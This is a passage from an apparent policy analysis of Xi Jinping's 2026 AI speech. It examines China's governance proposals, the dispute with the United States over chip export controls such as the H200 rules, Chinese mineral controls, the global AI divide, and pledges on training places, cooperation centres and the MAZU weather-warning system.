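Xi's 2026 speech brought back human control, a phrase from 2023. The Action Plan has only the vaguer "controllability". That wording is a little odd, because on the day the plan was released, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the same conference that advanced AI was like a pet tiger cub that might kill its owner once grown, as Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* reported. Xi also added "loss of control", which Arcesati, in the DigiChina collection, calls his first known reference to that risk in connection with AI specifically. He had used the term in January at a Politburo study session, but about future technologies in general.

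Lu, in the same collection, noted that Xi made safety the second of his four points, whereas Chinese leaders used to leave it to the end of their remarks or mention it in a catch-all phrase. Lu also noted Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, roughly those that arise within the technology and those that follow from its use. Some of Xi's remedies, including emergency response and risk testing, were already in the Action Plan.

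The passage on culture mostly repeats China's AI+ initiative, which asked countries to use AI to preserve "the diversity of world civilizations and the unique culture of different countries". Xi used nearly the same nouns, but he warned that AI must not damage heritage, whereas the initiative had invited countries to digitise it. His sequence of traditional, emerging and future industries also closely follows the initiative.

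Xi's speech left out the call for caution over military AI, but it was still in the white paper, where China asked that weapon systems "remain under human control at all times". The two texts are only a month apart, so Xi was more likely choosing topics to suit a conference about trade and development than changing policy.

### A strategy, or the same words again?

Chinese academics present the documents as stages of a plan. Tsinghua CISS's *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026), published just before the conference, treats the 2023 Initiative as the foundation and the later proposals as steps from principle to practice. Researchers at Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance argue that global AI governance has been moving from principles to mechanisms, training and projects since the 2025 Action Plan. Both institutions belong to Chinese universities and have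 reasons to find their government consistent, but some of the evidence supports them. China won a UN resolution nine months after the Initiative, and the agreement on WAICO was signed just under a year after Li proposed the organization.

China had also followed this route before, and has now founded two international organisations in two years. According to the white paper, China and other countries began work in 2022 on the International Organization for Mediation, a body for settling disputes between states. Thirty-three countries signed its convention in Hong Kong in May 2025, and it opened that October.

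Repeating the same phrases also helps Chinese officials, who have to apply the leader's words, and foreign diplomats, who look for language they can support at the UN. On this view, the speech's lack of novelty is a sign that the policy has settled.

Sceptics can point out that four of the five items on Xi's list of "international public goods" are texts, which do not themselves train engineers or connect data centres. Schaefer, another DigiChina contributor, notes that China's earlier attempts to set up organisations for governing technology have not been especially successful. Lu doubts that anyone can yet tell whether the new attention to safety is strategic or opportunistic. Asia Society gives a reason for caution in its account of the conference, reporting that Chinese regulators still concentrate on information security and politically sensitive content, and give less attention to AI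 that escapes human control.

China's policy may also have changed while its wording stayed the same, which makes it harder to argue that there was a single plan. China supported talks on a UN institution in 2023 and opened its own in 2026, and it described both as multilateralism. It may have planned this from the start, or it may have lost patience with the UN. The published texts fit either explanation.

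The view that China has followed a steady strategy is best supported on aid to developing countries, where the 2024 plan and the 2026 speech both contained promises that outsiders could count. The support is weaker on safety, where Xi used a richer vocabulary in 2026 but set no deadline or test. Even on aid, outsiders can count only what the government publishes. The deadline for the ten workshops passed in December 2025, and six months later the government reported in the white paper only that it had held "multiple" workshops.

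## What was Xi objecting to when he spoke of "overstretching" national security?

In the second of his four points, Xi asked governments to keep AI under human control and "at the same time" (同时) to oppose two practices. In the official English of the speech, these are "overstretching the national security concept" where AI is concerned, and ranking one country's security above everybody else's. "At the same time" makes the second request a limit on the first. Xi was asking states to guard against AI's dangers without using danger as a pretext.

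Xi was objecting to states defining national security too broadly. The Chinese verb *fanhua* (泛化) means to generalise, or to apply something too widely. In Chinese official usage, a state does this when it labels ordinary trade or technology a security matter and then restricts it. The objection implies that some goods really are sensitive, so the dispute is over which ones. Xi didn't say which goods he would include.

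Xi objected to putting one country's security over that of others. On this view, a restriction that answers a real danger may still be unfair if it makes one state safer by leaving others weaker or poorer. In Chinese, Xi spoke of a state's "own" security (本国安全), which points a little more directly at the offending state than "one country's" in the official English translation. The idea comes from the Global Security Initiative, a set of principles Xi proposed in April 2022, which holds that no country should pursue its own security at the expense of others.

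### Why reporters heard a criticism of Washington

Xi named no country, but Ng and Chan called the remark a longstanding Chinese complaint and attributed it to American-led restrictions on China's access to technology. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI* that Xi used the speech to "needle Washington without naming it". Zheng (2026) found the challenge to American dominance unmistakable in the DW report *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*.

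The best evidence for this reading is that Chinese ministries use the same phrase against the United States by name. On 17 November 2026, after Washington tightened its chip rules again, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the US had "repeatedly overstretched the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). In a Chinese-language statement the same day, the commerce ministry accused "the American side" in exactly the words Xi used in Shanghai, 泛化国家安全概念.

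Xi may have been objecting to more than US policy. The Jakarta Post and DW both reported the quotation alongside US and EU restrictions on technology imports from China. But Xi limited his complaint to "the field of AI", where the American controls on chips are by far the largest restrictions.

### How a control works: the case of the H200

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs these controls and has widened them in stages since October 2022. They apply, for example, to the Nvidia H200, a chip that data centres use to train and run AI models.

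The Bureau's control list describes sensitive goods by their technical properties. For AI chips, the main one is "total processing performance", which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. The list entry for data-centre chips starts at 4,800, so a company needs a licence to send an H200 to China.

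The Bureau used to review licence applications for chips this powerful with a "presumption of denial", meaning that it would refuse unless the applicant gave it an unusual reason not to. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 and a rival chip from AMD, the MI325X, in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. It moved chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second to case-by-case review. The MI325X scores about 20,900, so officials seem to have set the limit just above the products that Trump had already agreed to sell. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are well over it.

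Among other conditions, an applicant must show that American customers will not wait longer because of the sale, and that its total shipments to China of a chip such as Nvidia's H200 will not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list anyone in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries who will use the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each batch to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application stated.

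Enforcement is the weakest stage because officials have to trace goods through other countries. The Bureau can demand a seller's records and ask a foreign government to let its agents inspect a warehouse, and the Justice Department can prosecute. These powers don't show officials where a particular chip is today.

The licences had produced very little trade by the time Xi spoke. On 14 July, three days before the speech, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of the chip to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Yet his office had approved sales of more than 879,000 AI chips to China, out of 3.4 million requested, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed in November. The approvals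 ran from December 2025 to May 2026, and US records mark them "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

Beijing caused part of the delay. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that China had allowed in a limited number of H200s under its own import licences. Most of each Chinese company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. On paper, that conflicts with the January rule, which keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites abroad.

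### What changed between July and December

The United States has both tightened and loosened its controls. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the earlier limits, then allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In 2026 it relaxed the rules for China in January and tightened them for other countries in November.

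The November rule covers rented computing power. A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to use one over the internet, in a data centre in Malaysia, for example. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading chips over several sites. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

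| Measure | At the time of the speech | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H200 and similar chips for China | Case-by-case licences, few deliveries | Same rule, with limited deliveries |
| More powerful chips for China | Presumption of denial | Unchanged |
| Chinese firms' remote use of chips abroad | Widely seen as a loophole | Licence needed above the threshold |
| Advanced chips for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand | No licence needed in practice | Licence needed, unless the customer is American |
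| AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system of January 2025 | Still in the regulations, not enforced | Mostly rescinded |

The United States also controls exports of chipmaking machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced kind, and Japanese firms supply other essential tools, so American controls work much better if the Dutch and Japanese governments cooperate. Bills in the Senate would compel them to match the American restrictions, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

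Company blacklists add restrictions based on the buyer rather than the product. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence for American goods that others could buy freely, and has included Huawei since 2019. The Pentagon keeps a separate list of companies it believes work with the Chinese military, but that list does not by itself stop chip sales. The two departments can reach opposite conclusions about the same firm. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reported that all four Chinese companies highlighted in the House committee's records are on the Pentagon's list. They include Alibaba and Tencent, for which the Commerce Department had approved chips.

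Members of Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, coordinate on minerals, chipmaking and data centres so that they depend less on China. The group bans nothing, and its members signed a declaration rather than a treaty. The Philippines has joined, along with the partners already mentioned. The Chinese government has objected to "exclusive groups" in AI since 2023, so Xi may have had Pax Silica in mind, but it is harder to condemn friendly countries for buying from one another than to condemn a ban. Membership also gives limited protection. Singapore took part in the founding summit in December 2025, and eleven months later the Bureau put it on the list of five countries that present a higher risk of diversion.

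Restrictions on the AI models themselves, such as Washington's limits on foreign access and each government's warnings against the other's AI, are newer and less orderly. One concern is that the most capable models can help attackers break into computer systems. Yet the November rule abolished the export-control category for model weights that the AI Diffusion Rule had created.

### The American case

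A data centre can use the same chips to train a customer-service assistant one month and, the next, a program that finds weaknesses in another country's networks or picks out targets in satellite pictures. The seller cannot tell from the order which it will be. American officials therefore argue that if the buyer's promise is the only safeguard, it is safer not to sell.

Computing power is also the easiest ingredient of AI to restrict. People can easily copy data and published methods, but chips are physical goods that only a few companies make, and a developer needs thousands of them to train a leading model.

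American officials often go beyond the argument about military risk. The January rule refers to the need "to maintain the United States' technological superiority". John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in its *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026) that the November rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". Xi's complaint is strongest here, because if security includes staying ahead, almost any Chinese progress in AI counts as a threat, including in medicine or manufacturing. The American answer is that a lead in a technology with so many military uses is itself a form of security, and that nobody can keep a lead in the military uses alone.

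The administration's own conduct weakens that answer. A government convinced that the H200 endangered the country would be unlikely to license the chip for a quarter of the price. In a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security, Kessler gave an economic reason for the sales, saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". He also pressed staff to approve them faster, three people told The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In November, Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions on one suspect company to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, ABC News reported.

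That company was Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that supplied computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, and the Justice Department later took over with a criminal inquiry. Investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, but nobody has proved this.

The case brought Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," Huang said (quoted in Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers were getting the company's advanced chips into China.

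Huang denied that Nvidia had broken the law or knowingly diverted anything. He said the chips were diverted further down the supply chain, through "our customers' customers' customer". The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia had tried to inspect its shipments to Megaspeed until it got the impression that the firm did not want it to open all the boxes. Nvidia then stopped selling to Megaspeed, but has found no proof of smuggling there. Senators also questioned Huang about a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, which he had not reported to Nvidia's board.

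His testimony supports the American claim that China is obtaining restricted chips, but does not indicate how many. Mollman reported that the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, had opened the hearing by warning that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Two bipartisan bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, would add further controls.

### The Chinese case

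Part of Beijing's objection is that the controls punish companies for their nationality. The presumption of denial covers any firm based in China, or with a parent company there, regardless of its products or conduct. A start-up that translates medical records faces the same presumption as a supplier of weapons software. American officials would reply that Chinese law can oblige any company to help the state, so past good behaviour guarantees little.

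Guo called the November rule "economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", a Chinese term for one country applying its laws to people in another. The description has some basis, because the remote-access control applies to American-origin chips anywhere in the world, even after a foreign company has built them into its own product. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry complained that Washington was interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries and disrupting the semiconductor supply chain. Neither ministry gave a figure for the damage.

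The November rule is also a clearer example of Xi's point about ranking than anything in force when he spoke. A data-centre company in Thailand or Indonesia now needs an American licence for advanced chips, while an American-owned competitor in the same city may be exempt if its supplier reports the sale. Thailand's prime minister had spoken at the opening in Shanghai, and Indonesia had signed the WAICO agreement the day before. The United States singles these countries out because it believes smugglers use them, but much of the burden falls on their own companies.

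### Did the controls slow Chinese AI?

American export controls have plainly hurt China's supply of hardware. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia and AMD sought permission to sell 3.4 million chips to China, which suggests a demand that Chinese factories could not meet, although some of the applications may have been speculative. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power of the AI supercomputers in its data and China about 15%. The data covered only a fraction of the world's AI supercomputers, and Chinese owners have reason not to disclose theirs.

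The effect on models is much smaller. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the 2022 rules. V3 competed with leading American models that had probably used far more hardware. Scarcity may have led DeepSeek's engineers to find more efficient methods. But the company still had thousands of good American chips, bought before Washington restricted them in 2023, so V3 is weak evidence of what a developer could do without them.

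Specialists who spoke to Zheng after the conference disagreed about how well the controls had worked. Laila Khawaja of Gavekal Research called them partly successful because they had made it harder for China to produce chips cheaply and in volume. But she said that a significant number of foreign chips still arrived through the grey market and that Chinese firms could rent computing power abroad, a gap the November rule was meant to close. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thought the attempt to slow China's advanced AI had failed at many levels and had badly damaged American companies' research budgets and supply chains. The two judgements are compatible if Khawaja is mostly describing chip production and Triolo is mostly describing AI models. The shortage now seems to hurt Chinese companies most when they try to serve large numbers of users, since each answer a model gives takes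 computing power.

The controls also gave Chinese buyers a reason to try domestic chips. James argues that the H200 arrived too late for Nvidia because domestic chips had already taken over the market. China's own policies also contributed to that shift. Its government was subsidising the chip industry long before 2022, and it held back the H200 after the US had agreed to its sale. We can't know how Chinese chipmaking would have developed without the controls, but both governments' policies have encouraged it.

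### Does China follow its own principle?

China also uses export controls, and its strongest are on minerals. It dominates the mining or refining of several that chipmakers, carmakers and weapons manufacturers need. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors. In December 2024, a day after a new round of American chip controls, it banned their export to the United States. In April 2025 it extended the licence requirement to seven rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets.

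The commerce ministry went much further on 9 October 2025. Under its new rules, a company outside China would have needed Chinese permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Officials would have reviewed applications case by case if the materials were for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. The rules were the kind of long-arm jurisdiction that China accuses the United States of exercising, and they applied a security test to AI. The ministry suspended them a month later as part of a trade truce with Washington, before the foreign-goods provision took effect. ABC News still called the truce fragile in November 2026. The earlier licensing system for minerals stayed in place.

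China restricts exports of technology as well as materials. Since 2020 its restricted list has included algorithms that recommend content to individual users, which gave the government a say in any sale of TikTok. China has also restricted sales to American military suppliers. In January 2025 it banned exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to 28 US organisations. By the time of Xi's speech it had imposed further limits on American defence firms in retaliation for US sanctions on Chinese technology companies, according to a headline accompanying Ng and Chan's report.

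When the October rules caused alarm, China's commerce ministry defended them, saying that its controls were not bans and that it would approve lawful applications for civilian use. It also said that the American control list had more than 3,000 items and China's only about 900. Chinese officials present most of their measures as answers to American ones, and the measures often did follow American ones. Restrictions on arms manufacturers are also easier to defend as security policy than restrictions on a whole country's industry.

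The reply works less well for the October rules, which would have applied to civilian manufacturers worldwide, most of them in countries that had done nothing to China. It also doesn't address how national security should be defined, but Xi is in a weak position to complain about that because his own definition is broad. The "holistic" concept of national security he introduced in 2014 covered eleven fields from the start, including the economy, culture, technology and natural resources, and Chinese officials have since added AI.

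## What is the "new historical injustice", and what did China offer against it?

Xi's complaint about security restrictions primarily served China's own interests. He also complained on behalf of poorer countries, asking governments to help them in order to "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI".

Some reports overstated this sentence. According to Semafor, Xi warned that new injustices "were emerging" from unequal access, but he spoke of something that countries could still avoid. KrASIA, republishing a Nikkei Asia article, wrote that he pledged to ensure equal access to AI capacity-building, but he pledged only training places, cooperation centres and a weather-warning system.

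### The argument behind the phrase

Xi didn't say what the old injustice was. The most likely candidate is the unequal spread of earlier technologies, because he opened by comparing AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Many countries missed the early gains from steam and electricity, often while under colonial rule. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated in 1982 that China and India together made more than half of the world's manufactured goods in 1750 and about 8% in 1900. On this reading, Xi was warning that AI could open a similar gap, and that countries that start late may stay behind for generations.

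The word "injustice" (不公) also implies somebody is at fault, which "divide" does not. A country may lack AI because its electricity supply is poor, because it can't afford the best models, or because another government has forbidden the sale. Only the last is clearly a wrong done by someone else, and it is the one China complains about on its own behalf. By using one word for all three, Xi linked China's grievance over chips to the much older grievance of poor countries.

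Others had already made the comparison with colonialism more bluntly. *Global South must remain vigilant against technological colonialism* (Vox South, 2024), a commentary on China Daily's website, called fair access to technology an inalienable right. Outside China, the Daily Star's *Why the Global South should rewrite AI's colonial code*, an opinion piece from Bangladesh, compares data to the coffee and cocoa of colonial trade. It cites Kenyans who label images for American companies and Venezuelans who remove toxic content from chatbots, for low pay and with no share in the product. *AI investment divergence posing challenges for least developed nations* (Khan, 2026) reports that government ministers at an investment conference in September warned of a "colonisation of advanced tech".

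In *What Does Xi Jinping's Landmark AI Speech Mean for the Global South?*, Powell read the speech as a rejection of "techno-colonialism" and technological monopolies. Xi used neither term in Shanghai. The complaint about monopolies comes from his 2023 Initiative.

The same history can also support a more competitive policy. *China's AI Strategy* (Di, 2025) also starts from the Industrial Revolution, but is about China's strategic competition with the United States. A Chinese official could sincerely want poorer countries to share in AI and also want them to get it from China.

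### How wide is the divide?

Computing power is the most unequally shared ingredient of AI. Two weeks before the speech, a new UN scientific panel published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The panel found that two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the world's leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026). That matches Pilz and colleagues' estimate for the United States and China, so the panel may have used the same incomplete data. The Daily Star's article puts Africa and Latin America together at 3%, without giving a source.

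These figures put China on the privileged side of the divide. It has far less computing power than the United States but far more than any country it proposes to help.

Model development is similarly concentrated. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index counted 40 notable models from American organisations in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from all of Europe.

Use is more widespread. UN News (2026) reported that over one billion people use conversational AI every week. But people in richer countries are much more likely to be among them, and the gap is growing:

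| Share of working-age people using AI | Global North | Global South | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points |

The first row comes from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and the second from the company's next report, Microsoft (2026). Microsoft sells AI services and bases its estimates largely on data from its own products, adjusted for differences between countries, so the trend is more reliable than the exact levels. Use is also rising in the South, but more slowly.

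A country doesn't have to build leading models to use AI widely. The United Arab Emirates came first in Microsoft's ranking, at 70.1%, while the United States was 21st, at 31.3%. But the Emirates are rich, and Microsoft's earlier *AI Diffusion Report* found that the gap widens sharply among countries with an income per person below $20,000. It also estimated that nearly four billion people lack the electricity, internet connection or computing needed to use AI.

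Language is a separate obstacle. In Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, fewer people use AI than the countries' incomes and internet access would predict. Better language support also seems to increase use. Microsoft attributed part of the faster growth in AI use in South Korea, Thailand and Japan in early 2026 to models that had become better at Asian languages. This supports the practical side of Xi's point about culture, since developers can widen access by training on more languages.

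Skills are harder to measure, but the International Monetary Fund's index of countries' readiness for AI covers education and the workforce, along with infrastructure, innovation and regulation. On a scale from 0 to 1, advanced economies score 0.68, emerging markets 0.46 and low-income countries 0.32, according to Fudan University's *Experts praise Beijing's role in bridging global AI divide*. The IMF compiled the index from data for 2023 and earlier, so it describes where countries started better than where they are now.

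### What cheap models change

Xi's warning is weakest if the injustice means lacking access to a good model. KrASIA cites Stanford's 2026 report, which found that Anthropic's leading model outscored DeepSeek's by only 2.7 percentage points in March. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models or use its chatbot for free. Microsoft estimated that Africans used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions did. AI has reached poor countries sooner after its invention, and at a lower price, than any earlier industrial technology.

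The World Bank also sees a "golden opportunity" for low-income economies. In August it told them to seize it, but warned that the window for doing so was narrow (Fitzgerald, 2026, *World Bank warns developing countries have narrow window to embrace AI*).

But a free model still needs hardware. The largest open models require a rack of advanced chips, so a hospital in Malawi would probably have to rent computing power from a company abroad. A free model also does little for people without electricity.

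The industrial comparison suggests another difficulty. In the nineteenth century, British mills supplied colonial India with plenty of cheap cotton cloth. Indian spinners and weavers lost much of their market, and India lost the industry under a colonial government that didn't protect it. If AI follows that pattern, a country could have excellent, inexpensive AI and still send most of the profits and skilled jobs abroad. Cheap models reduce the gap in who uses AI, but they don't by themselves reduce the gap in who builds and owns it. If that second gap is the injustice, low-priced Chinese AI could add to it just as American AI could.

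Besides supplying a product, China's offer would therefore have to leave people in the receiving countries able to build, adapt or at least choose AI for themselves.

### The 5,000 training places

Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years, or "opportunities in AI training and seminar programs" in the official English. The Chinese word 名额 means places or quotas, so one person who attends two courses could take up two places. Xi did not give the length or level of the courses, so a place could be on a master's programme or at a week of lectures.

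The total comes to 1,000 places a year. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, has just over 130 members. If China divided the places equally among them, each country would get about 38 over the five years, or seven or eight a year. The five-year total is roughly one place for every million people in the developing world outside China.

The number is small even by China's standards. In 2024 Xi promised Africa 60,000 training places in all subjects over three years. A year later China's weather agency offered to train 2,000 people over three years and to provide 100 scholarships and 50 posts for visiting scholars, according to China Daily's *Chinese solution provides 'early warnings for all'*. Japan's government announced in August 2025 that it would train 30,000 people in AI for Africa alone.

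| Offer | Places | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi's AI courses, all developing countries | 5,000 | 5 years | 1,000 |
| China's weather agency, early warning | 2,000 | 3 years | about 670 |
| Japan, AI skills for Africa | 30,000 | 3 years | 10,000 |
| China, all subjects for Africa | 60,000 | 3 years | 20,000 |

The table counts a short online course and a year in a laboratory as one place each, so it compares the number of places offered, not their value. Training seven officials a year could make a real difference to a small country whose government has only a few people working on AI, but it would do little for Nigeria or Indonesia.

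It is also unclear how many of the 5,000 places are new. The Belt and Road News Network reported that China had been expanding its AI courses for Southeast Asia, Central Asia and the Arab states since the beginning of 2026. The government could count those courses towards the total, and could also count the weather agency's courses, since forecasting now relies on AI.

Even official figures for past training are hard to follow. China Daily's *China's AI weather agent being deployed globally* (2026) reported in June that nearly 1,000 people from more than 100 developing countries and regions had trained in China on early warning since 2024. In People's Daily's *AI-powered weather warnings reach across the globe* (2026), a weather agency engineer gave the same total in late October but counted from 2023. To check Xi's pledge, outsiders would need an annual count of participants, their home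 countries and the length of each course.

### Six cooperation centres, some of them already under way

The second promise was to set up "international AI application cooperation centers" with six groupings: the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States (CELAC), the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO) and BRICS. The SCO is a security and economic group that includes China, Russia, India and the Central Asian states. BRICS is named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and has since added other members. In Chinese, Xi said that China would build centres *for* (面向) these groupings, but the official English version uses "with". The Chinese wording more easily allows for centres that China designs, hosts and runs.

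At least three of the six built on earlier work. The China-BRICS AI development and cooperation centre, for example, already existed in July 2025, when it set up a committee of companies at that year's conference. The committee's first product was a guide to global expansion for AI firms, according to China Daily's *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation* (2025). Such a guide helps Chinese exporters at least as much as it helps the countries that receive their products.

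The ASEAN centre is the most advanced example of what Xi described, and has almost the same name. China's national planning commission and the regional government of Guangxi, which borders Vietnam, launched construction of the centre in Nanning in September 2025. Xinhua's *China-ASEAN AI application center construction officially launched* (2025) lists its tasks as building AI infrastructure, offering open-source platforms and training people. VietNamNet reported that the centre had an exhibition of Chinese companies' AI products by the time Vietnam's Communist Party leader visited in 2026. The outlet described the centre as a joint creation of Guangxi and the ASEAN countries and a flagship of the "Digital Silk Road", the technology branch of the Belt and Road programme.

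When Xi promised ASEAN an AI centre, it already had two Chinese ones. According to SESEC's *New China-ASEAN AI Cooperation Mechanism Launched in Beijing*, a rival ministry, China's industry ministry, helped to establish the second, the China-ASEAN AI Industry Innovation Center, whose priorities include applying large language models in industry. ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, spoke at its inauguration in Beijing on 24 May 2026 and thanked the ministry and its research academy for arranging the event (Kao, 2026, *Opening Remarks*).

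Chinese companies have organised to pursue the same market. The chip designer Moore Threads, the robot maker AgiBot and the telecoms manufacturer ZTE helped found a 55-member alliance for China-ASEAN cooperation. According to Chinascope's summary of a People's Daily report from May, they want to work on applications, compliance and the mutual recognition of standards. A country that adopts one supplier's technical standards will find it easier to keep buying from that supplier.

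For the SCO, China unveiled a plan for an AI application centre in Tianjin in May 2025 and invited the other members to help build it, according to CGTN's *China invites SCO members to jointly build AI application center* (2025). Lingua Sinica noted that state media publicised the proposal heavily, but that the full text was still unavailable in March 2026. In the AI passages of their September 2025 declarations, the SCO's leaders mentioned Kazakhstan's Alem.AI centre and a proposed Central Asian centre in Dushanbe, Tajikistan, but not the one in Tianjin.

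Xi did not say who would pay for the centres. The Chinese verb he used, 建设 ("build"), suggests that China would bear at least the initial cost. The SCO's leaders agreed only to use their existing consortium of banks and to support one another's AI projects "on a voluntary basis", according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. Xi named no host city, sponsoring ministry or opening date for the Arab League, African Union and CELAC centres. His deadline for all six centres is July 2031.

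A centre could be a showroom for Chinese products, or it could give foreign researchers chips and data for their own projects. Either would satisfy the wording of the pledge, but an ASEAN start-up would benefit much more from the second. How much computing time a centre gives to outsiders and who chooses the projects would help show which kind it is.

### How MAZU works

China's third and most concrete promise was to help 30 countries use MAZU, a weather-warning system that the China Meteorological Administration launched at the 2025 conference. MAZU stands for "Multi-hazard, Alert, Zero-gap and Universal" and is also the name of a goddess whom Chinese sailors ask for protection from storms.

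According to *At MAZU's 'birthplace'*, a Global Times report (Lin, Yu and Chen, 2026), a forecaster using MAZU starts with a live map built from China's Fengyun weather satellites and ground stations, and can compare predictions from Chinese, European, American, Japanese and German models side by side to see where they disagree. The system then helps the forecaster issue a warning and estimate the consequences, such as which crops, fishing boats or railway cargoes a storm may damage.

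The predictions come from two kinds of model. A conventional numerical model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how air, heat and water move between them, which takes a supercomputer. An AI model learns patterns from decades of past weather and applies them to the latest observations. It needs a lot of computing power to train but little to run. One of MAZU's AI models, Fengqing, produces a 15-day global forecast in under three minutes, according to People's Daily. Others in the same family cover sudden local storms and the longer-term climate.

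The simplest way for countries to use MAZU is through the internet, with the computing done in China or at sites the agency has set up in Singapore and Cairo. A customised version adds local data and hazards. In Pakistan it includes the country's own radar and tools for floods from glacial lakes, and in Jordan it issues warnings in Arabic, according to China Economic Net's *Can AI Help the World Prepare for Extreme Weather?* (2026). A "box" available since November runs the system on site, so a weather office can keep working if its internet connection fails.

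### Where MAZU runs, and how well

By October 2026 eight countries had the customised version: Pakistan, Ethiopia, the Solomon Islands, Jordan, Sri Lanka, Mongolia, Djibouti and Nepal. More than 50 others were trying it online, according to China Economic Net's *China's MAZU All-in-One Box Makes Global Debut at COP31 Forum* (2026). In July, *China's AI weather warning system Mazu expanding across Global South* (Peng, 2026) reported seven countries and 40 online users, but it took those figures from a Chinese official and People's Daily, so they are not an independent count.

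Seven of the eight countries had the system before Xi spoke, and only Nepal joined between July and October. If all eight count towards the 30, China has 22 left and needs to add between four and five a year. The online version had already reached more than 30 countries, so the pledge goes further only if it refers to local versions. Xi's Chinese wording (落地应用) suggests practical use on the ground, and People's Daily later specified "the customized MAZU solution".

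Nepal's case raises the question of how much work customising involves. China gave its weather service the online version on 29 August, after a deadly mudslide at a border crossing between the two countries. By 22 September it had delivered a system customised for Nepal's terrain, hazards and data, according to Xinhua's *China delivers customized MAZU early warning solution to Nepal* (2026). Less than four weeks is admirably quick in an emergency, but it left little time to test the system against local weather.

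Other deliveries are upgrades for existing users. Djibouti's new version forecasts weather in 3-kilometre squares instead of 9-kilometre ones, updates every six hours and warns port workers of sandstorms and hot winds. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai-developed weather early-warning system expands overseas application* (2026) said the new version would enter service by the end of the year. Sri Lanka received a box on 1 November that was also due to enter service by the end of the year, according to Global Times' *China's Mazu early weather warning box makes global debut* (2026).

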